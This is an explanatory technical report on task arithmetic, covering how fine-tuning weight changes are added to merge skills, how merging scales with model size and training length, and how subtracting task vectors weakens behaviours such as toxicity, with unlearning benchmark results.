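# Task arithmetic: adding, subtracting and merging the weight changes made by fine-tuning

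## What is a task vector, and what would it mean for two of them to add up?

Task arithmetic is a family of methods for changing what a neural network does by adding and subtracting its weights, without further training. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs and intermediate results to produce an output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

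Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large general dataset, which is the more expensive stage, and then fine-tune the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as solving maths problems or recognising traffic signs. The base model is the model just before a given round of fine-tuning, and θ0 stands for its weights. A chat assistant that has already gone through several rounds of training is therefore the base model for whoever fine-tunes it next.

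### The task vector

Write out all the weights of a model in a fixed order and they form one long list, a vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, entry by entry:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ0

If a model had only three weights, and fine-tuning moved them from (0.20, −1.00, 0.70) to (0.25, −1.00, 0.60), the task vector would be the difference, (0.05, 0, −0.10). A "task" here is any pairing of a dataset with a loss function. The task vector is calculated the same way whether the data train a skill, such as arithmetic, or a disposition, such as agreeableness or caution.

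Researchers apply the vector τ by multiplying it by a number λ, called the scaling coefficient (α in some papers), and adding the result to the base model's weights θ0, which gives θ0 + λτ. Setting λ = 1 restores the fine-tuned model exactly, λ = 0 leaves the base model unchanged, and values in between give a blend of the two. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. This is called negation, and it is meant to weaken whatever the fine-tuning trained the model to produce. Researchers who try it also test the edited model on a control task, which the edit should not harm, to measure side effects.

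Merging means building one model from the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training on their tasks. The simplest method is to add the task vectors together, scale the sum by λ, and add it to the base weights, giving θ0 + λ(τA + τB). Practitioners choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. The merged model is no bigger than the base model and takes no more compute to run.

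Many of the fine-tuned models come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a procedure that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W0 and learns a change to it as a product BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a rank-4 update needs fewer than 100,000 entries, compared with about 151 million for a full update. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the file that stores one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the original size, which can be added to W0 or subtracted again, so a LoRA fine-tune has a task vector like any other. To add two of these task vectors, one has to add the products B1A1 and B2A2. Adding the factors first and then multiplying gives (B1 + B2)(A1 + A2), which contains two cross terms, B1A2 and B2A1,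 that neither fine-tuning run produced.

### Why the models must share a starting point

Entry-by-entry subtraction only makes sense if both lists of weights have the same length and layout, so the models must have the same architecture. Normally they must also share a base model.

The units inside a layer of a network have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with the weights leading in and out, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of d units has d! such orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units, and the counts for all the layers multiply (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*, doctoral thesis). Two networks trained from separate random starts generally end up with different orderings, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units.

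*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) describes an early experiment in averaging the weights of two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own small dataset. The averaged network was bad when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network.

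*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) later made such comparisons more exact by defining the error barrier between two networks, which is the highest error along the straight line between their weights minus the average error of the two ends. A barrier near zero means that the networks can be blended with little increase in error. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models were also closer together in weight space. On a set of clip-art images, two models fine-tuned from pretrained weights were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two trained from random weights.

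That result is a little at odds with the digit networks, for which a shared random start was enough. A likely explanation is that shared training is what matters. As Crisostomi recounts, the 2019 work found that copies of a standard vision network stay connected if they separate after an early phase of training, but may not if they separate at the very beginning. Pretraining provides plenty of shared training, and the small digit networks perhaps needed very little.

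The rule has exceptions, since some algorithms reorder the units of one network to match another before averaging. But Ilharco and colleagues worked only with models from a common base, which were plentiful. They counted over 3,000 public models fine-tuned from a single version of BERT, an older language model.

### Before 2022

People averaged model weights long before they subtracted them. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the practice to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, who averaged successive points along one optimisation run. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) adapted it to deep networks in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, gaining 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on the ImageNet image benchmark. For the separate goal of combining models into one that inherits their abilities, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) cites Utans (1996)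 and Singh and Jaggi (2020). The nearest ancestor of the task vector came from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and then blended its original weights θ0 with the fine-tuned weights θ1 using the formula (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1. On altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, this beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 points. The formula can be rewritten as θ0 + α(θ1 − θ0), which is the original weights plus a scaled task vector. In the same year, Matena and Raffel (2021) used the word "merging" for averaging models to pool their capabilities in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, and gave each weight more influence on the average where the model's output was more sensitive to it. Ilharco and colleagues then worked with the difference θ1 − θ0 itself. This let them reach weights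 that don't lie between existing models, by adding several differences to the base or subtracting one from it.

### Weights always add, behaviour may not

Two task vectors from the same base model can always be added, because they are lists of numbers, and the resulting model will run. But it may not behave like a combination of the two. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) explain in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* that a task vector describes a change in weights, while people judge success by behaviour, and the two need not match.

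They do agree in one case, when a network's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, because adding to the weights then adds to the output in exact proportion. Wortsman and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging two models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs. But a deep network feeds the output of one layer into the next, so weights in different layers multiply each other.

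The smallest network that has this property has two weights, one after the other:

output = w1 × w2 × x

Take the input x = 1 and base weights (1, 1). Suppose one fine-tuning run gives task vector A = (0.5, 0) and another gives B = (0, 0.5).

| Model | w1 | w2 | Output | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Base + A | 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| Base + B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
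| Base + A + B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | +1.25 |

Each vector adds 0.5 by itself, so addition predicts 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 for the pair. The merged model gives 2.25 because (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, and the ab term adds another 0.25 when a = b = 0.5. Vector A therefore adds 0.5 when applied to the base model and 0.75 when applied to a model that already contains B.

As the edit gets smaller, the surplus shrinks faster than the separate effects do. With both vectors scaled by λ = 0.1, the separate effects are 0.05 each and the product term is 0.0025, or 2.5% of the separate effects' sum. At λ = 1 it is 25%. This is normal for a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a function as a straight line (or flat plane) near a given point. In any network, the effects of small steps away from the base model nearly add, but this isn't guaranteed for longer steps.

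A and B are also orthogonal, meaning that their dot product, 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 0.5, is zero. They interact even though they change different weights and so can't have a sign conflict, where two task vectors push the same weight in opposite directions. Ilharco and colleagues observed that task vectors from different image tasks are usually close to orthogonal, and speculated that this is why adding them does so little damage. Orthogonality may well help, but the toy model shows that it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because two identical task vectors add up perfectly in a network whose output is w1x + w2x. Whether task vectors add up depends on how the network combines the weights they change.

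### Three standards

"The vectors add up" can mean at least three things, and papers on merging do not all have the same one in mind.

In the most practical sense, two task vectors add up if the merged model keeps both skills. The usual measure is normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. When Ilharco and colleagues merged pairs drawn from eight image-classification tasks, the average was 98.9%. That is a strong practical result, but accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. Suppose that in the toy model both tasks count an output above 1.4 as correct. The base model fails, each single-vector model passes at 1.5, and the merged model passes at 2.25. The merged model's normalized accuracy is 100%, even though its output differs from the predicted sum.

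In a second sense, two task vectors add up if neither changes the model's outputs on the other task's inputs. Adding a traffic-sign vector, for example, should not change how the model classifies satellite photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement and give a formula for it. It does not require linearity, so doubling a vector need not double its effect on its own task. A vector can also leave other tasks' inputs unaffected and still perform badly on its own. The property does assume that the tasks have separate inputs. Traffic signs and satellite photographs are separate, but a disposition like caution is supposed to show on almost any input, so it is hard to say which inputs belong to one disposition and which to another.

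In the most literal sense, two task vectors add up if their effects on the model's output sum exactly. The merged model's output should then equal the output with A plus the output with B, minus the base model's output, which would otherwise be counted twice. In the toy model, that is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.0. For language models, Zhu and colleagues apply the same formula to the logits, the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. They get the single-vector outputs by running the model with each vector alone, at the same scaling coefficient as in the merged model, so that nonlinearity in one vector's effect isn't mistaken for an interaction between the two.

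These standards are related, but they can't be ranked from weakest to strictest. If each vector has no effect on the other's inputs, then only one vector affects the output on any given input, so the combined model keeps both skills and the effects sum exactly. An exact sum by itself doesn't guarantee that either skill survives. If A raises a score by 0.5 on every input and B lowers it by 0.5, the changes sum exactly to zero and both skills are lost.

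Whether two vectors add up also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the base model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, vector A makes "yes" twice as likely as "no", and vector B makes it three times as likely. Adding logits multiplies the odds, so the prediction for the pair is six to one, or about 86% "yes". Adding the changes in probability would predict 92%. Even the toy model is perfectly additive if one takes logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Zhu and colleagues accordingly describe their formula as a chosen way of making additivity measurable. Logits are a reasonable choice for a language model, but a claim that two vectors "do not add" is incomplete without the scale used.

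In this report, interference is the loss of performance caused by merging fine-tuned models. Interaction is the part of the merged model's behaviour that the sum of the separate effects doesn't account for, and it can be harmful, harmless or useful. The surplus of 0.25 in the toy model is an interaction without interference. Zhu and colleagues use "interference" to mean interaction. They measured it in real language models and found that ordinary benchmarks could miss it.

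## How well does adding task vectors combine skills?

Ilharco and colleagues reported 98.9% for merged pairs, the easiest version of their test. They fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP for 2,000 steps on each of eight tasks, which were to recognise car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday scenes and two sets of satellite or aerial images. They then merged every possible subset of the eight task vectors. When all eight were available, the best merged model reached a normalized accuracy of 91.2%, about eight points below the 99.4% reached by a single model fine-tuned on the eight datasets together. Unlike joint training, merging did not require gathering the datasets in one place or retraining the combined model when a new task was added.

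These figures overstate how much adding task vectors helps, because CLIP could already do the tasks to some extent. Before any fine-tuning, the largest CLIP model in the study had a normalized accuracy of about 69%, calculated from the accuracies published for each task. Most normalized scores in this literature call for the same caution, because papers rarely subtract the base model's performance.

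The average also depends on which tasks it includes. Across all eight tasks, merged models tended to improve as Ilharco and colleagues added more vectors, because each new vector covered another task. But on average over only the tasks whose vectors had been added, the merged models fell further behind the specialists as the number of vectors grew.

Values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, and the random seed used in fine-tuning made little difference. For two vectors, λ = 0.5 is the same as averaging the two fine-tuned models' weights. The accuracy of these merged models had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of ensembles, which run both models and average their outputs. The ensembles were slightly more accurate on average.

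### Language models and borrowed vectors

For text, Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, a Google language model, that other people had fine-tuned and posted on Hugging Face, a public repository of models. The tasks ranged from judging film reviews to summarising news. Merged pairs kept an average of 96.7% of the specialists' performance. The results varied more than for images, and some merged models outscored the specialists.

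"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tested whether other people's task vectors could improve a model at a single task. The researchers fine-tuned T5 on each of four language-understanding tasks, then tried adding task vectors from 427 public checkpoints and kept the one that helped most on held-out data. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on individual tasks. This is a modest improvement for such a large search. It suggests that a large enough collection contains a vector that helps a little, but it doesn't show that a typical vector helps.

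### Task analogies

Addition and subtraction together allow a more ambitious operation. Suppose that A is to B as C is to D, and that there are task vectors for the first three but not for D. Ilharco and colleagues estimated the missing vector as

τD ≈ τC + (τB − τA)

One of their examples was judging whether a Yelp review is positive or negative, with labelled reviews available only from Amazon. They trained one vector to classify Amazon reviews and two more simply to predict text, one on Amazon reviews and one on Yelp reviews. The difference between the two text-prediction vectors should capture how Yelp's language differs from Amazon's. Adding it to the Amazon classification vector gives an estimate of a Yelp classifier:

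τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

They used one scaling coefficient for the sentiment vector and another for the two text vectors, and ran the experiment in both directions. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Target | Model | Fine-tuned on the other site's labels | Analogy | Fine-tuned on the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | T5-small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
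| Yelp | T5-base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp | T5-large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon | T5-small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon | T5-base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon | T5-large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

A classifier trained on one site's reviews already works well on the other's. The analogy improved it every time, closing between a fifth and four-fifths of the small gap that remained.

Another experiment used photographs and sketches of objects from 125 classes, split into two groups. To recognise sketches of lions, for example, one can add the vector for photographs of lions to the vector for sketches of dogs, then subtract the vector for photographs of dogs. Averaged over three CLIP models and four targets, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as from labelling a hundred examples of the target. The gain averaged about 6.3 points for sketches and 0.5 for photographs,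 which CLIP already recognised well.

This comparison was with the unedited base model, so it doesn't show whether the sketch vector alone produced the improvement. The coefficients suggest that the other vectors helped too. When each vector had its own coefficient, the best values averaged 0.32 for the two added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one. If subtraction were useless, its coefficient should have been near zero.

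The most striking analogy result is less convincing. Combining vectors for queens, men and women raised the largest CLIP model's accuracy at recognising pictures of kings from 0% to 100%. But each of the three fine-tuning runs had taught the model to give its pictures the same new label, "something", and the only other options in the test were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A model that had learned to label any portrait "something" would pass even if it couldn't distinguish kings from queens.

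### When addition worked best

Ilharco and colleagues measured the angles between their task vectors with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and the main exceptions were pairs of similar tasks. Handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs all involve reading digits, and their vectors had some of the highest similarities, as did those for the two satellite datasets. These exceptions are more informative than the near-orthogonality of the other pairs, because two random directions in a space with tens of millions of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly orthogonal.

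The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, also mattered. In a test with digits and satellite images, higher rates reduced accuracy gradually for the individual models and more steeply for the merged model. The team recommended caution with high rates and suspected that such rates explained some of the uneven results with downloaded T5 models, which had been trained without coordination.

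A task vector pointed in almost its final direction early in fine-tuning, and the merged model's accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Ilharco and colleagues saw this as a way to save computing power. Later work found that stopping early could also improve the merged model.

### Larger models and more experts

Most early experiments merged a few models with under a billion weights. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM-2 language models at four sizes, from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. At each size they used both the raw pretrained model and an instruction-tuned version, which they had trained further to follow written instructions on a wide range of tasks, excluding those used for testing. They fine-tuned each of these base models on eight kinds of task, such as summarisation and answering questions, which gave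 64 specialists, or "experts". They merged two, four, six or eight experts at a time with four methods, for a total of 384 merging experiments.

These are their results for task arithmetic, as a percentage of each expert's own performance:

| Base model | Size | 2 experts merged | 8 experts merged | Joint training on all 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1B | 66 | 39 | 87 |
| Raw | 8B | 68 | 42 | 106 |
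| Raw | 24B | 72 | 46 | 120 |
| Raw | 64B | 80 | 67 | 96 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1B | 91 | 86 | 96 |
| Instruction-tuned | 8B | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Instruction-tuned | 24B | 96 | 92 | 98 |
| Instruction-tuned | 64B | 100 | 93 | 99 |

Larger models merged better, but instruction tuning the base model made more difference than size. With eight experts, going from 1 billion to 64 billion weights without instruction tuning raised the score from 39% to 67%, while instruction tuning the smallest model raised its score from 39% to 86%. At 64 billion weights with instruction tuning, all four merging methods, including TIES-Merging, scored 93%.

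Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning separates skills more cleanly in the weights. Another possible explanation is that an instruction-tuned model can already do many of these tasks fairly well, so merging puts less of its performance at risk. Scores divided by the expert's performance can't distinguish the two explanations, for the same reason that the 91.2% has to be read alongside CLIP's 69%.

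They also tested tasks that none of the experts had trained on, and merging beat joint training only with the largest instruction-tuned models. Scores here are percentages of the base model's performance. Merging eight instruction-tuned experts with 64 billion weights each gave 109%, compared with 105% for joint training. The two tied at 118% with 24 billion weights, and joint training was ahead at the smaller sizes. With raw models of 64 billion weights, merging gave 135% and joint training gave 172%.

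Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, seem at first to have found the opposite about the number of experts. They built 10,866 merged models from Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, with up to nine experts and 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Their measure was cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. On average it fell as they merged more experts, following the formula

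expected loss = L∞ + A / (k + b)

where k is the number of experts, L∞ is the level at which the loss flattens out, A sets how much there is to gain, and b is a small correction. Larger models had a lower L∞ and usually a smaller A. If b is zero, two experts achieve half of the possible improvement over one, and five achieve 80%. In practice most of the gain came by the fifth or sixth expert.

Wang and colleagues' theory explains the 1/k by treating merging as averaging. The average of k randomly chosen task vectors varies around the overall mean with a variance that shrinks as 1/k. The loss curves upward around that mean, so less variance means a lower loss. The limit L∞ is the loss of a model that has received only the average of all the task vectors, which keeps what the experts share and dilutes what is particular to one of them.

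That largely removes the conflict with Yadav and colleagues, who tested merged models on their own experts' tasks and found that they did worse as more experts were added. Wang and colleagues averaged over random sets of experts, including sets with no expert in the field being tested, so a new expert often added a missing skill. Their experts also had a lot in common. Five specialised in branches of mathematics and three in sciences, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions in the mathematics and science data.

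### How long to train before merging

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that merging the best individual experts is often a mistake. They repeated the eight-task CLIP experiment with a small CLIP model, using experts saved after 2 to 2,048 training steps, and did the same for T5 on seven language tasks. They reported plain accuracy because normalized accuracy would have divided each result by a different expert's accuracy.

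With CLIP, the experts' average rose from 88.4% after 256 fine-tuning steps to 90.0% after 2,048, but merging them by task arithmetic gave 72.7% at 256 steps and 69.8% at 2,048. The T5 experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9% over the same period, while the merged model lost 3.7 points. The decline after merging was larger for LoRA experts. With CLIP, their merged score peaked at 67.0% after 128 steps and had fallen to 61.1% by the end. The 2,000 steps that Ilharco and colleagues used, and many later papers copied, were therefore too many for the best merge.

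Horoi and colleagues traced much of the damage to unusual or mislabelled training examples. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the total loss, so they dominated the rest of the training. To measure memorisation, the team trained 40 models per dataset, each with different examples left out, and compared the confidence of models that had trained on an example with that of models that hadn't. The difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for hard examples, but stayed at or below 0.01 for easy ones. Merging then undid much of what the late training had added. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of those that the experts classified correctly but the merged model got wrong.

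Horoi and colleagues found that removing even the hardest 1% of training examples made the merged model worse. Stopping training early worked better. When they stopped each T5 expert once its validation accuracy no longer improved, after 485 steps on average, the merged model reached 75.0%, compared with 70.1% when the experts trained for the full 2,048 steps.

*On Task Vectors and Gradients* offers a more mathematical explanation. That 2025 paper starts from the fact that the first step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L(θ0), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(θ0) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After one step on each of two tasks, the sum of the task vectors is

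τA + τB = −η∇LA(θ0) − η∇LB(θ0) = −η∇(LA + LB)(θ0)

After one training step, adding the task vectors is exactly equivalent to training on both tasks together. From the second step on, each expert computes its gradient at weights the other never had, and the match with joint training gets worse as their weights move apart. In the paper's experiments, merging fully trained models was often no better than merging models trained for a single pass through the data.

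Short training is a good default for task arithmetic, but not a rule for merging in general. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained LoRA experts on the newer Qwen 3.5 models, with up to 4 billion weights, for between a quarter and five times the length that was best for each expert alone. Plain averaging did best with undertrained experts and lost 14 to 23 points by the longest training. TIES-Merging, which discards small and conflicting weight changes, did best with overtrained ones. Task arithmetic came between the two, and its best training length varied with the subject; for mathematics, it was only a quarter of the length that was best for the expert alone. Horoi and colleagues had found that long training hurt TIES-Merging too, but their LoRA updates had rank 8, compared with 16 in the newer study, and they had also found that higher ranks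 reduce the damage.

The advice about learning rates needs a similar qualification. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, argue that the benefit of merging depends on the amount of randomness in training, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the number of examples used per step. Most of their tests averaged two networks trained on the same task, and in these the benefit rose and then fell as randomness increased. On a dataset of small images, merging added 1.2 points of accuracy at a learning rate of 0.2 but 0.2 points at 0.01, even though the single networks were about equally accurate. They report that moderately high randomness also worked best when adding task vectors from different tasks, but that models trained this way combined less well with models trained at other levels of randomness. In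 *CABS+* (2026), merged performance also peaked at a middle learning rate, 0.00002, and was lower at 0.00005.

Merging models fine-tuned at very different learning rates is riskier. *DisTaC* (2025) started with eight CLIP experts trained at the same rate, then retrained one at ten times that rate, which made its task vector much longer. Every merging method then performed worse, by up to 14%. When all the vectors share one scaling coefficient, a value large enough for the seven short vectors can be far too large for the long one. This is a problem for anyone merging models from a public repository, where each contributor chose their own training settings.

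### Predicting which models will merge

Practitioners usually find out whether models merge well by merging them. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested whether some weight updates survive merging better than others. They took 824 factual questions that a Llama model with 3 billion weights got wrong, and trained a separate LoRA update for each on a relevant Wikipedia page. This corrected the answer in 639 cases. They then merged each successful update with many random sets of others and counted how often the model still answered the question correctly.

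Some corrections survived merging far more often than chance would predict, and others far less. The size of an update barely predicted whether its correction would survive, with a correlation of about 0.1. The best predictor was how close the base model had been to the right answer before training. A likely explanation is that merging weakens every update, and a correction that needed only a small change can still work after its update is weakened. It mattered little which other updates were in the merge. Updates that had always survived kept doing so even when the researchers merged them with the ones that survived least often.

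Rahamim and colleagues saw the same pattern in 81 language tasks, where merged models tended to be more accurate on tasks that the base model already did well. That evidence is weaker, because a merged model that had completely lost an update would still perform as well as the base model. The factual questions avoid this problem because the base model got them all wrong.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, dispute the idea that mergeability is a property of a single model. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models with five methods. For each pair, they calculated 28 measures of similarity before merging and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the merged model's normalized accuracy. They held out every pair involving one task, fitted the weights on the rest, and repeated this for each task. Predictions for the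 held-out pairs had an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.70 with the actual results, depending on the method and the size of CLIP. The predictions are useful for ranking candidates, but they leave at least half of the variation unexplained. Task arithmetic was among the harder methods to predict.

The most reliable sign that a pair would merge poorly was a large difference between the two models' gradients, which means they would respond differently to further training. Leaving out the gradient measures reduced the average correlation by 0.13 to 0.15. Pairs also merged better when their task vectors were close together and when the vectors' strongest directions overlapped.

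The finding about overlap is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Ilharco and colleagues that vectors combine well because they are orthogonal, since some shared structure apparently helps. The finding about distance fits that suggestion more easily. For two orthogonal vectors, the squared distance between them is the sum of their squared lengths, so "close together" mostly means "short", and brief training at a modest learning rate produces short vectors. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a bound that is consistent with the finding about distance. When two models are averaged, the loss can exceed the mean of their two losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between them.

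Zhou and colleagues found that the most useful measures differed between merging methods, and they take this as evidence that how well an update merges depends on the method and on the update it is merged with. But none of their 28 measures records how well the base model already did the task, which Rahamim and colleagues found to be the best predictor. Rahamim and colleagues tested the effect of merging partners only with single facts, not whole skills, and mainly with one merging method. Both could be right if some updates survive almost any merge and the rest depend on what they are merged with.

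## What does subtracting a task vector remove?

Subtracting a task vector usually weakens the skill or behaviour the fine-tuning strengthened, often with little harm to the rest of the model. Recent tests suggest this is closer to suppression than erasure. In experiments from 2026, a sizeable share of the facts missing from edited models' answers came back when researchers sampled several answers or rounded the weights.

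### How negation works

Say a developer wants a language model to write fewer insults. Negation starts by making the problem worse. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model on insulting text and subtracts the resulting task vector, scaled by λ, from the base model's weights:

θ0 − λτ

The developer then searches for the λ that weakens the behaviour most without harming a control task beyond a set limit.

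For image models, Ilharco and colleagues required the edited model to keep at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on the control task. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2024) used the same rule and tried 20 values of λ for each vector. The loss on the control task is small partly because the search rejects any λ that breaks this limit. The important result is how much the target behaviour decreases within that limit.

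Blending the base and fine-tuned models keeps the weights between those of two trained networks. Subtracting the task vector from the base model instead moves the weights away from the fine-tuned model, with no trained network to aim for. This relies on the assumption that if moving toward the fine-tuned model strengthens a behaviour, moving away from it weakens that behaviour.

### Image tasks and toxic text

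Ilharco and colleagues tested this on the eight image tasks that they also used for merging, with ImageNet as the control task. They edited a separate copy of CLIP for each task. These are the average accuracies for the largest model, in per cent:

| Model | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
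| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. It reduced ImageNet accuracy as much as negation did, but lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for negation. So the forgetting came from the direction of the task vector, while any change of that size might have reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount.

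Gradient ascent, the more obvious way to unteach a task, trains the model on the target data but adjusts the weights to raise the loss. This wiped out the target tasks and most of the model's other abilities too, probably because the loss has no upper limit, so the weights can keep moving further from their starting values. Negation instead uses ordinary training, which slows down as the model learns the data, and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

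The negated models still did better than random guessing, which would average about 5% across the eight tasks, given their numbers of classes. Average accuracy fell less for the two smaller CLIP models, from 48.3% to 24.0% and from 55.2% to 21.3%.

For text, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on online comments rated above 0.8 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights, generated a thousand texts, and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

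| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The comparison with training on non-toxic comments is the most useful, because most people would try that first. Negation reduced toxicity further and raised perplexity less. Perhaps the model learned little from non-toxic comments because 95% of its output was already non-toxic, while toxic comments gave it a strong signal that negation could reverse. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic text by destroying the model's ability to write.

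This is a good result for negation as a way to change what a model tends to do. But counting toxic texts only measures how often the model produces them, and it may still be able to produce them after it stops doing so.

### Why subtraction can overshoot

Subtracting a task vector can also make a behaviour stronger. Suppose a behaviour's strength is w², where w is a single weight. The base model has w = 0.2, and fine-tuning raises it to 1, so the task vector τ is 0.8. Subtracting τ from the base model gives w = −0.6, which raises the behaviour's strength from 0.04 to 0.36.

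| Model | w | Strength, w² |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Base − 0.25τ | 0 | 0 |
| Base − 0.5τ | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Base − τ | −0.6 | 0.36 |

Subtracting a quarter of the vector removes the behaviour completely, subtracting half of it achieves nothing, and subtracting all of it makes the behaviour nine times as strong as in the base model. Written out, the strength after negation is

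(0.2 − 0.8λ)² = 0.04 − 0.32λ + 0.64λ²

For small λ the middle term dominates and the behaviour weakens, but for larger λ the squared term dominates and the behaviour strengthens again. The two-weight network described earlier, whose output is w1 × w2 × x, behaves this way if fine-tuning moves both weights from 0.2 to 1.

The effect of subtraction also depends on the base model. If the base model had w = 0, the middle term would disappear, and subtracting even a tiny part of the vector would create a behaviour that the base model did not have. Trying several values of λ protects against overshooting only if the developer can measure the behaviour, which is easy for traffic sign recognition but harder for a disposition that rarely appears. The next section covers a proof of when negation works, and linearized fine-tuning, which makes it work better.

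### What unlearning benchmarks found

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as a copyrighted book or someone's medical records. The ideal result is a model retrained without that data, but retraining is usually too expensive. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested negation and five other methods on one Llama 3.1 model and two Qwen3 models. They asked about facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and scored forgetting as

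1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

so that 100% means that the model no longer answered any of the questions correctly. They also asked about the same facts indirectly. A chain question might ask on which continent a person held citizenship, without naming the country. Other questions required reasoning backwards from a false consequence or ruling out alternatives. Negation had these scores, in per cent:

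| Model | Direct | Chain | Backwards | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 60.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 69.0 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 31.6 |

The edited models stopped answering most of the direct questions they used to get right, but they could still use many of the same facts in other kinds of reasoning. Elimination questions may slightly exaggerate how much the models retained, since narrowing down the options also helps a model that has lost the fact. Even so, testing only with direct questions would overestimate how much negation removes.

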